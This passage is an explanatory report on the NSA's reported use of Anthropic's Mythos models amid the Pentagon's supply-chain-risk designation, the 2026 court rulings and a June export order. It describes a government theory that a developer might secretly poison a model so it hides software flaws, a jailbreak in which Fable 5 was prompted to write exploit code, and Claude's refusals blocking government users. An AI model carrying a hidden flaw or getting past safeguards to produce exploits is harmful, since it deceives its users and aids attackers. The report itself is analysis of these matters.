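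The groups also shared Amodei's worry that AI could assemble scattered records into a picture of someone's life. For example, purchased phone location data may not include names, but an AI system can match the phones to people faster than any analyst could.

They supported Anthropic but wrote that its reported acceptance of work on data from foreign intelligence surveillance raised important questions about what the company meant by "mass domestic surveillance". They see messages collected under Section 702 as a large part of the problem, because the government keeps Americans' messages for years and lets analysts search them without a warrant.

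The government answers that its safeguards work. In a fact sheet dated 25 March, it said that the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9% of its searches for Americans and that the Justice Department and an FBI audit office had reviewed all of those searches, according to IBTimes UK. The Justice Department's inspector general found a similar rate, 98.6%, for the year to April 2025, but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were entirely over.

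These figures cover the FBI, so they are weak evidence about the NSA, and they may leave out the disputed filtering. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article critical of the government in Homeland Security News Wire, said that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had used filters to reach Americans' messages without logging this as searches. If so, compliance rates would not count it. The court's opinion would help settle this, but on 26 October senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that the administration had missed the 13 September legal deadline for releasing it.

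### Who could enforce the limit?

Anthropic would have had little power to enforce the limit itself if the new contract worked like the old ones. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called those earlier limits "purely contractual", since the company could not block a forbidden use or see one directly. The seller in Ohio would be even less able to enforce the limit, since she would not know that the NSA had her email or what the contract said about it.

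OpenAI says it has a better method. It runs its own safety filters on the cloud systems that serve the Pentagon and keeps employees with security clearances involved, which it claims lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon respects its limits. But these filters would have trouble with the Ohio email. To apply a ban on Americans' data, a filter would need evidence that the seller is American, which the text may not contain. It might also need information about how the NSA got the message and why the analyst was asking about it.

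The NSA could do some of this more easily. It could label messages that involve known Americans, record every question put to the model and have its own lawyers and auditors check the records. The agency would then be supervising itself, though a contract could require it to report violations to Anthropic staff with the right clearances. The six engineers whom Anthropic reportedly placed at the NSA might notice some violations, but they could hardly review the whole agency's work.

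Stronger rights for Anthropic would also have revived Michael's complaint that the company wanted an "operational veto". A right to inspect intelligence work or suspend the model would look much more like a veto than a written promise Anthropic could not check. The White House may have found the data limit acceptable partly because it left control with the NSA.

If Anthropic discovered a violation, it could try to end the contract or refuse to supply new versions, but it could not switch off the model the NSA already had. Little money would be at stake. NDTV Profit, relaying a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, says government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. That share may not include all government use, because agencies have often accessed Claude through other companies' platforms.

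Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the NSA as a customer, but it would have other reasons to avoid a fight. The company warned in its prospectus that hostile government action could also drive away commercial customers, partners and investors. It had already had one such conflict over a contract, and a second might cost it far more than the NSA's payments.

### Was the contract signed?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known public report that Anthropic and the government signed the contract. The last direct account of its status is from 22 May, when the Times reported that they were finalizing it. A classified contract needs no public announcement, so the lack of a report does not show that the talks failed.

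Later evidence is ambiguous. The "prior arrangements" that Defense One mentioned in June might have included the contract, but its source did not explain the phrase. On 27 August the California court wrote that the government was "discussing collaboration" with Anthropic on Mythos in a range of sensitive settings. That suggests at least some agreements were still being negotiated three months after the Times report, though the NSA's may not have been among them.

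Some public deals are easy to mistake for the NSA contract. Poulson reports in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that the government reactivated Anthropic's status as a federal contractor on 12 June and that the Federal Communications Commission ordered a $1 trial of Claude in July. The trial and the discount agreement of 27 October both covered sensitive but unclassified information. Business Today describes the agreement as open to federal, state and local agencies.

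Contract papers released in September do not settle the question either. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the four companies' July 2025 agreements and later changes to them, and include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

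In a letter to investors quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic's founders wrote that the company already worked with the federal government, state governments and US allies in areas including "intelligence collection". This was the closest they came to confirming intelligence work, but they did not name the NSA. The phrase could refer to work for an ally, since Poulson found that Australia's counterpart to the NSA had disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic.

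Two days after that article appeared, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out the NSA using the company's models, with or without a signed contract.

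## Did the government's continued use weaken its case in court?

The government's dealings with Anthropic over Mythos counted against it in California, but the government still won in Washington. Judge Lin took the dealings as a sign that officials did not fear sabotage, though she had enough other evidence to rule for Anthropic. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Two of its three judges held that Section 4713 covers a supplier that openly limits what its product will do, so the government did not have to suspect Anthropic of bad intentions.

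### The contradiction

A critic of the designation could put the argument like this:

1. The Pentagon designated Anthropic because it feared that the company would sabotage its own models.
2. An intelligence agency would not rely on a model if its leaders thought the maker might sabotage it.
3. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, relied on an Anthropic model after the designation, reportedly with White House permission.
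4. So the government did not really fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

The argument is strongest against the case the government made to Lin. By the summer its lawyers were describing the danger as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic would secretly build a flaw into a new version of Claude. A classified network is one of the worst places for a poisoned model. If the NSA used a poisoned model to look for weaknesses in the government's own systems, the model could leave out the ones its maker wanted to leave unfixed.

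Officials could answer that an agency may accept a risk for one purpose and refuse it for another. Freedom Bunker reports that Michael treated Mythos as a special case in May, saying it was particularly good at finding and patching security flaws. The NSA can run Mythos on an isolated network, have analysts check each flaw it reports, and stop using it if the results look wrong. A commander whose software fails in battle may have no time for such precautions. But if they were enough for the NSA, they might have been enough for other parts of the department too.

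An agency can also distrust a supplier and still rely on it because the alternatives are worse. A country may keep buying gas from a hostile neighbor until it has built another pipeline, and those purchases don't prove trust. The chip shortage gave the NSA a similar reason to keep using Anthropic's models in May. This explanation is weaker for Mythos than for older versions of Claude, because the NSA reportedly adopted Mythos after the designation, and the planned contract suggests officials wanted more than a stopgap.

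The government's best reply is that Anthropic's limits matter for weapons but not for intelligence work. Michael made roughly this argument for the designation on CNBC in November, when he called Anthropic a risk because its terms ruled out things the department needed to do, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If that is right, the NSA could use Mythos without contradicting the designation. But in March Michael had warned of sabotage, not the open refusal he described in November.

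The argument also depends on treating the government as a single decision-maker. Hegseth signed the designations in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Wiles worked outside his department, so her decision is weak evidence of what he had believed months earlier. But the Pentagon later had a chance to reconsider. On 4 June Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the designation, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The designation remained in force, so the Pentagon evidently stood by it more than six weeks after Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos.

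### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the California case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. She set aside the Section 3252 designation and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also rejected some claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

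Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin inferred the motive from the timing and from what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its statements to the press as a reason for distrust.

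The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Its own lawyers made that harder by writing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have been enough to spare the company punishment, which meant that the refusal alone did not explain the punishment.

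Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered Mythos at a later step in her reasoning. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, and they weigh its interests against the speaker's. Lin held that this test did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, but she applied it anyway and reached the same result. She wrote that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", which she considered inconsistent with any genuine belief that the company might secretly poison its models. She said the same of Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and of Michael's email saying a deal was close.

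Lin named the NSA only once, in noting news reports from around April that it and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. She did not mention Wiles's authorization or the classified contract. She wrote that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The government may have had a good explanation, perhaps a secret one, but its lawyers never gave it to Lin, so she could not weigh it.

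Government lawyers argued that Anthropic did not need a permanent injunction, partly because agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin answered that her March injunction had preserved those contracts. By the same reasoning, agencies that kept using Claude after March did not necessarily trust Anthropic. But the injunction did not require anyone to adopt Mythos, so it cannot explain the NSA's use of that new model.

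Lin's other findings did not depend on Mythos. On due process, she found that Anthropic had learned the factual basis for the Section 3252 designation only through its lawsuit. If the Pentagon had told the company earlier, Anthropic could easily have corrected what Lin called a "core misunderstanding" about its access to deployed models. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The judges there held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency.

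Lin also held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at hacks and other covert acts, not at a company's public position on contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin reasoned that the law would put no real limit on the secretary's power if stubbornness in a negotiation were enough to make a company an adversary.

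Hegseth had also skipped several safeguards. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran a different office, wrote it instead. The six identical notices Hegseth sent to congressional committees lacked the legally required discussion of less intrusive measures. The supporting analysis was ready one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which Lin took as a sign that officials had written it to justify a decision already made.

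### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Under the 2018 act, a company can challenge a Section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The Yale Journal on Regulation described the law as rarely used, so the judges had little earlier practice to guide them. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

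In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. He looked closely at how Anthropic trains Claude. The company disables some tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. Katsas noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

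The department's worries were mainly about reliability. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. He took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", without the trickery the word often suggests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes that definition from Anthropic's later petition, which also quotes him as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

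Katsas and Lin drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in Claude's refusals at the CDC or in an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. That finding is less reassuring to a commander who wants to know whether Claude might refuse a request at a bad moment.

Henderson rejected the majority's reading of the statute. In her view, the government cannot use this law to blacklist a company for being "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the hearing on 19 May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

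The judges also disagreed with Lin about the Constitution. Katsas held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and giving it a fair chance to contest it. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic favored more regulation of AI. Lin, however, had been concerned with the company's public criticism of the contract demand itself. The designation is easier to separate from Anthropic's general views on regulation than from that criticism, which Michael had cited in his memorandum.

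### Did the judges in Washington consider the NSA?

Katsas did not mention the NSA when he summarized the court's reasons at the start of his opinion. He had little need to, because he read the law as allowing the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic even if it considered the company entirely honest.

It is unclear whether anyone raised the NSA's use at the May hearing. Axios had reported a month earlier that the agency was using Mythos, so Anthropic's lawyer could have brought it up. The majority's published remarks concern the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box".

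Both sides had later chances to discuss it. The court asked for more briefs on 21 May and later extended the deadline to 4 June, well after the Times report. It ordered another round of briefs in late June, when it combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic. The docket entries do not show what questions the judges asked or whether either side discussed Mythos.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

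The two laws share much of their wording, but they differ in who can pose the risk and what that person must do.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
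| What they might do it to | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
| With what result | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the products work, or the information on them |

Because of the words "any person", Katsas could accept that Anthropic was no adversary and still uphold the designation, so the two rulings are compatible on that point. Katsas and Henderson disagreed on the harder question of whether a supplier can "manipulate" a product by openly building in limits that the customer dislikes.

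The statute's text gives Katsas some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the acts, introducing an unwanted function, when it could have applied the word to the whole list. But courts often read a general phrase such as "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the specific words before it. Following sabotage and malicious functions, a reader would not expect that phrase to include a usage policy that the customer has signed.

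The bigger problem with Katsas's definition is that it seems broad enough to cover every software company, since they all arrange and control how their products work. OpenAI, for example, says it runs its own filters on the systems it provides to the Pentagon, which gives it more control during use than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. If the Pentagon came to dislike one of those filters, it could apparently make much the same case against OpenAI. The law requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but those limits are weak if judges mostly defer to its findings.

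The NSA's use could matter most under Section 4713 because the Pentagon had to show why a complete exclusion was necessary, even if the law could apply to a company that wasn't hostile. The planned NSA contract suggests that the Pentagon could instead have used Claude for work that both sides accepted and bought another company's model for weapons. Officials might answer that the same contractors serve both kinds of program, so Claude could end up in weapons work anyway.

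### What each ruling left in force

Lin's ruling removed the Section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban. The D.C. Circuit did not overturn that ruling, so civilian agencies could buy Claude. But it left the Section 4713 designation in place, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, the Associated Press reported. The court did not order the Pentagon to remove every Anthropic product, so officials could still make an exception for the NSA.

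A third court may also become involved. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. That court put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Responses and the petition for rehearing

After the September ruling, Hegseth posted on X, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Anthropic said it disagreed and pointed out that another federal court had already held the parallel designation unlawful.

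In the Washington case, fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic, from groups that included former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one backed the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. After Lin's ruling, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He agreed with her that the words "national security" cannot end a court's review. His point about uncertainty is close to Katsas's, but it does not show that Anthropic was an adversary, as Section 3252 required.

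The rulings only partly match the party of the president who appointed each judge. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted in April that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and that Joe Biden appointed Lin. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). It warned that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also said that Hegseth had bypassed the notice Congress required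 and that the judges had overlooked plain evidence of retaliation.

Anthropic's argument about notice may be one of its strongest, because the panel's ruling appears to conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own recent decision in the Hesai case. The judges there would not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority in its case excused the Pentagon's procedural failings because earlier notice "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The government can reply that Section 4713 expressly allows officials to delay notice when there is an urgent national security need. The full court would then have to consider whether the need was urgent.

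*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians urged the court to rehear the case. A Trump-aligned think tank asked the court not to, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. That claim is hard to accept because two federal courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon may punish an American company over its contract terms.

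Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the court is willing to overrule such panels. The petition for rehearing was still pending in early December. Even if the court grants it, the designation will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges suspend it.

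## What happened to the NSA's access after May 2026?

In June, four weeks after the Times reported Wiles's authorization, a Commerce Department export order cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos. The order was separate from the Pentagon's designation. Commerce lifted it on 30 June, and in mid-August the Times reported that the NSA was still allowed to use Anthropic's products. That report, the last known direct account of the agency's access, does not specify which version of Mythos the NSA had or whether everyone who lost the model in June got it back.

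### The order of 12 June

Administration officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), reprinted from the Times. They cited a national security concern but did not define it. At 5:21 p.m. the company received formal notice of export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier.

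In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed a license to distribute either model abroad or to share it with anyone who was not a US citizen, including green card holders and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with possible intelligence uses.

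Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, so an export rule can apply to an office in San Francisco. Officials have usually reserved these restrictions for very sensitive technology, such as weapons systems. Earlier controls on AI models covered exporting their weights, but Lutnick's order covered merely using a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law.

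Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer's address or credit card does not show citizenship, and a mistake could have led to prosecution. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The jailbreak and Anthropic's objections

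Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Several people told the Times that a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had influenced the White House more than any other company's warning. Amazon also runs most of the classified cloud, so one of the intelligence agencies' main computing suppliers had helped bring about an order that took a model away from parts of the NSA.

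Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every other model tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company also argued that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

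Some officials shared Anthropic's doubts, though the company was defending a product it had just launched. Several told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things. The Commerce Department's own tests of Fable 5 had not revealed significant concerns either. But David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem and "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied this and said the company had been happy to discuss the problem.

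The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The two models share an underlying system, but Anthropic deliberately gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to trusted partners, who had little need for a jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported another worry that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That worry would better explain a rule about foreigners, but it wasn't a reason to keep the model from the NSA.

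### What the NSA lost

The reported terms of the order did not bar the NSA's own staff from using Mythos 5, since the agency hires only US citizens. NSA officials had no part in the decision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

One anonymous source told Defense One that some analysts learned on Friday, 19 June, that they would lose Mythos. Another told the publication that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The red teams, whose authority came through Project Glasswing, had also lost Mythos, according to the official who spoke to The Economist's defense editor.

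| Model | Did the order name it? | Anthropic's response on 12 June | Reported effect at the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Disabled it for all customers | Parts of the agency lost access |
| Mythos Preview | No | Said its other models were unaffected | Possibly still available; unclear for the red teams |
| Claude Gov | No | Said its other models were unaffected | None known |

The red teams' loss of access is hard to explain if they were using Mythos Preview, because the order did not mention that model. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says some American companies in Glasswing kept access to Preview. The red teams may have already switched to Mythos 5, or officials may have decided that Glasswing was no longer a safe basis for using any version. The official referred to "Mythos" in general, so the remark doesn't show which explanation is right.

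The date of the notice is also odd, because Anthropic had switched off Mythos 5 a week earlier, on 12 June. Analysts who reached it through the company's own service or a commercial cloud should have lost it that evening, yet some were now hearing that they would lose it. They may have been using a copy on a government network, which Anthropic cannot switch off, according to the evidence in the California case. If so, someone in the government probably told them to stop. Or the notice may have come late, after they had already lost access.

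### Did the May authorization protect the agency?

Wiles's authorization addressed only the Pentagon's designation, so it did not guarantee the NSA access to every Anthropic model. The June order came from another department under a different law. The authorization was also of limited use for any model Anthropic had withdrawn.

The authorization may still have applied to the model it was meant to cover, most likely Mythos Preview. If Wiles's decision was among the "prior arrangements" that let the NSA keep earlier versions, it remained in effect after the order. The June reports are therefore weak evidence that the White House had changed its mind about the NSA.

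These events are better evidence of poor coordination. Someone in the administration could have told Anthropic on 12 June to keep serving American intelligence agencies, whose employees' citizenship the government already verifies. Some NSA staff still lost access, which suggests that nobody arranged this in time for them. The White House and intelligence officials were then still pushing the classified contract forward, which the Times said would let the NSA use Anthropic's technology for intelligence analysis as well as for finding software flaws.

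The interruption came at an awkward time for the NSA. On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI could change cyber threats within months. The alliance expected both attackers and defenders to work faster.

### The partial release and the end of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. His letter went to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, who had met him during the talks. People familiar with the negotiations said that Amodei had kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

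Lutnick listed the approved institutions in an annex to the letter. Semafor quoted the letter but not the list, so it is unknown whether the NSA was on it. Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", which could include the NSA, since it defends networks, but could also refer to other agencies that do so, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to bring back the license requirement, according to The State of AI.

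The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so its return was more limited. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored the model to the organizations approved four days earlier and was still working with the government to extend access to Glasswing's other partners. In an update on 1 July, it wrote that access to both models was "now restored", but did not specify for whom. Lifting the controls removed the legal obstacle for the NSA, but does not show that the agency's analysts or red teams got Mythos 5 back.

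Lutnick said little in public about what Anthropic had promised. In the 26 June letter, he wrote that the company had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for its models. Four days later, he posted on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and ensure "alignment across the US Government" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). "Approve" goes further than the president's executive order of 2 June, which had only asked companies to submit new models for review voluntarily.

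Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- It would give designated government partners early access to models that advance capabilities important to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them.
- It would report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share its intelligence on threats before publishing it.
- It would set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
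- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it wrongly blocks harmless coding requests more often. None of the commitments mentions the Pentagon's designation or the two limits on surveillance and weapons.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. On the day of the partial release, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. So the June restrictions were not only a continuation of the feud with Anthropic, although Hegseth treated them that way. The day after the order, he wrote on X that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and that each passing day proved the department right.

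### The August account

The best evidence that the NSA kept or regained Mythos is a Times article published on 16 August, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026). It reported that, despite the original ban, the NSA "was still allowed to use" Anthropic's products. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. Current and former officials said that critical tests were under way to see whether the model could help break into highly protected foreign networks.

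This supports the Financial Times report from June about offensive work and is more specific about how far that work had gone. The officials described tests of what Mythos could do, not operations against a foreign government. One senior official who had recently left said that ending the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The article says the tests "were underway" but not when, so they could have begun before the June order. It also refers only to "Mythos", which could mean the Preview version that the order never covered. The phrase "still allowed" suggests that at least part of the agency's permission continued throughout, which fits what Defense One heard about earlier versions.

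Sanger and colleagues also found contradictory instructions elsewhere in the Pentagon. In mid-July the Air Force warned many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard they could ignore the warning for now. The NSA's position in August was less unusual than it had seemed in May, since even weapons makers had temporary permission to keep the software.

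### What officials said in the fall

On 2 September Lutnick appeared on stage with Brown at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina and then told Bloomberg that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael posted that the company was "still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and in the defense industry. Curi (2026) observed in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic.

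The two statements can both be true, because Lutnick was describing the company's relations with the government and Michael its legal status at one department. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop (*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026) that the position "seems contradictory because it is", and pointed to the NSA's reported use of Mythos. Civilian agencies were more welcoming. The Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" Claude.

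A week later Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, confirmed that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). This seems to leave the NSA in a shrinking minority, and the agency could account for some of the remaining tenth. But Michael may have counted only the armed forces, and "workload" could refer to users, programs or computing time.

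The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, four days before the deadline that the Pentagon's April memorandum had set for removing Anthropic's products. If the Pentagon kept to that date, the NSA needed an exemption or some other basis to continue using them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that contractors relying on Anthropic's models faced legal risk and disruption unless the company won its challenge. This could affect the NSA's access if a firm such as Palantir or Amazon was supplying the model.

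The later evidence about use is indirect. On 20 October, 17 former security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what the country could lose by excluding Anthropic. Neither that interest nor Michael's CNBC interview a month later, quoted by Freedom Bunker, establishes whether the NSA was still using the model.

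### Alternatives to Anthropic

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was also taking a key role in the government's new voluntary program for testing models before release, though the deputy director would not name the participating companies. If Anthropic is one of them, the NSA may see Anthropic's new models early, whatever the Pentagon decides about buying them. But permission to test a model for dangerous abilities would not necessarily let analysts use it in their daily work.

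No known public report describes an agreement between the NSA and OpenAI, whose February contract with the Pentagon excluded the agency. But OpenAI expanded its other government work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that on 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved one of OpenAI's products for military staff, but only for unclassified work. In November OpenAI said it was giving NATO's communications agency access to advanced models for cyber defense. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month as part of the work. So by then Anthropic was not the only company supplying governments with models for finding software flaws.

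OpenAI's terms might suit the NSA better than they would have in February. The company said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits resemble the two Anthropic had refused to give up, and the White House had reportedly been willing to accept a limit on Americans' data for the NSA. An agreement with OpenAI would still have needed classified hardware that could run its models.

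It is unclear whether the chip shortage had eased by December. If 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work really had moved to other suppliers by September, their models must have been running widely on classified networks. But these could have been smaller or older models on existing chips, so the figure does not show that Grace Blackwell racks had arrived. New racks might not have ended the NSA's interest in Mythos, since the officials who defended the model in August talked about its ability to find flaws.
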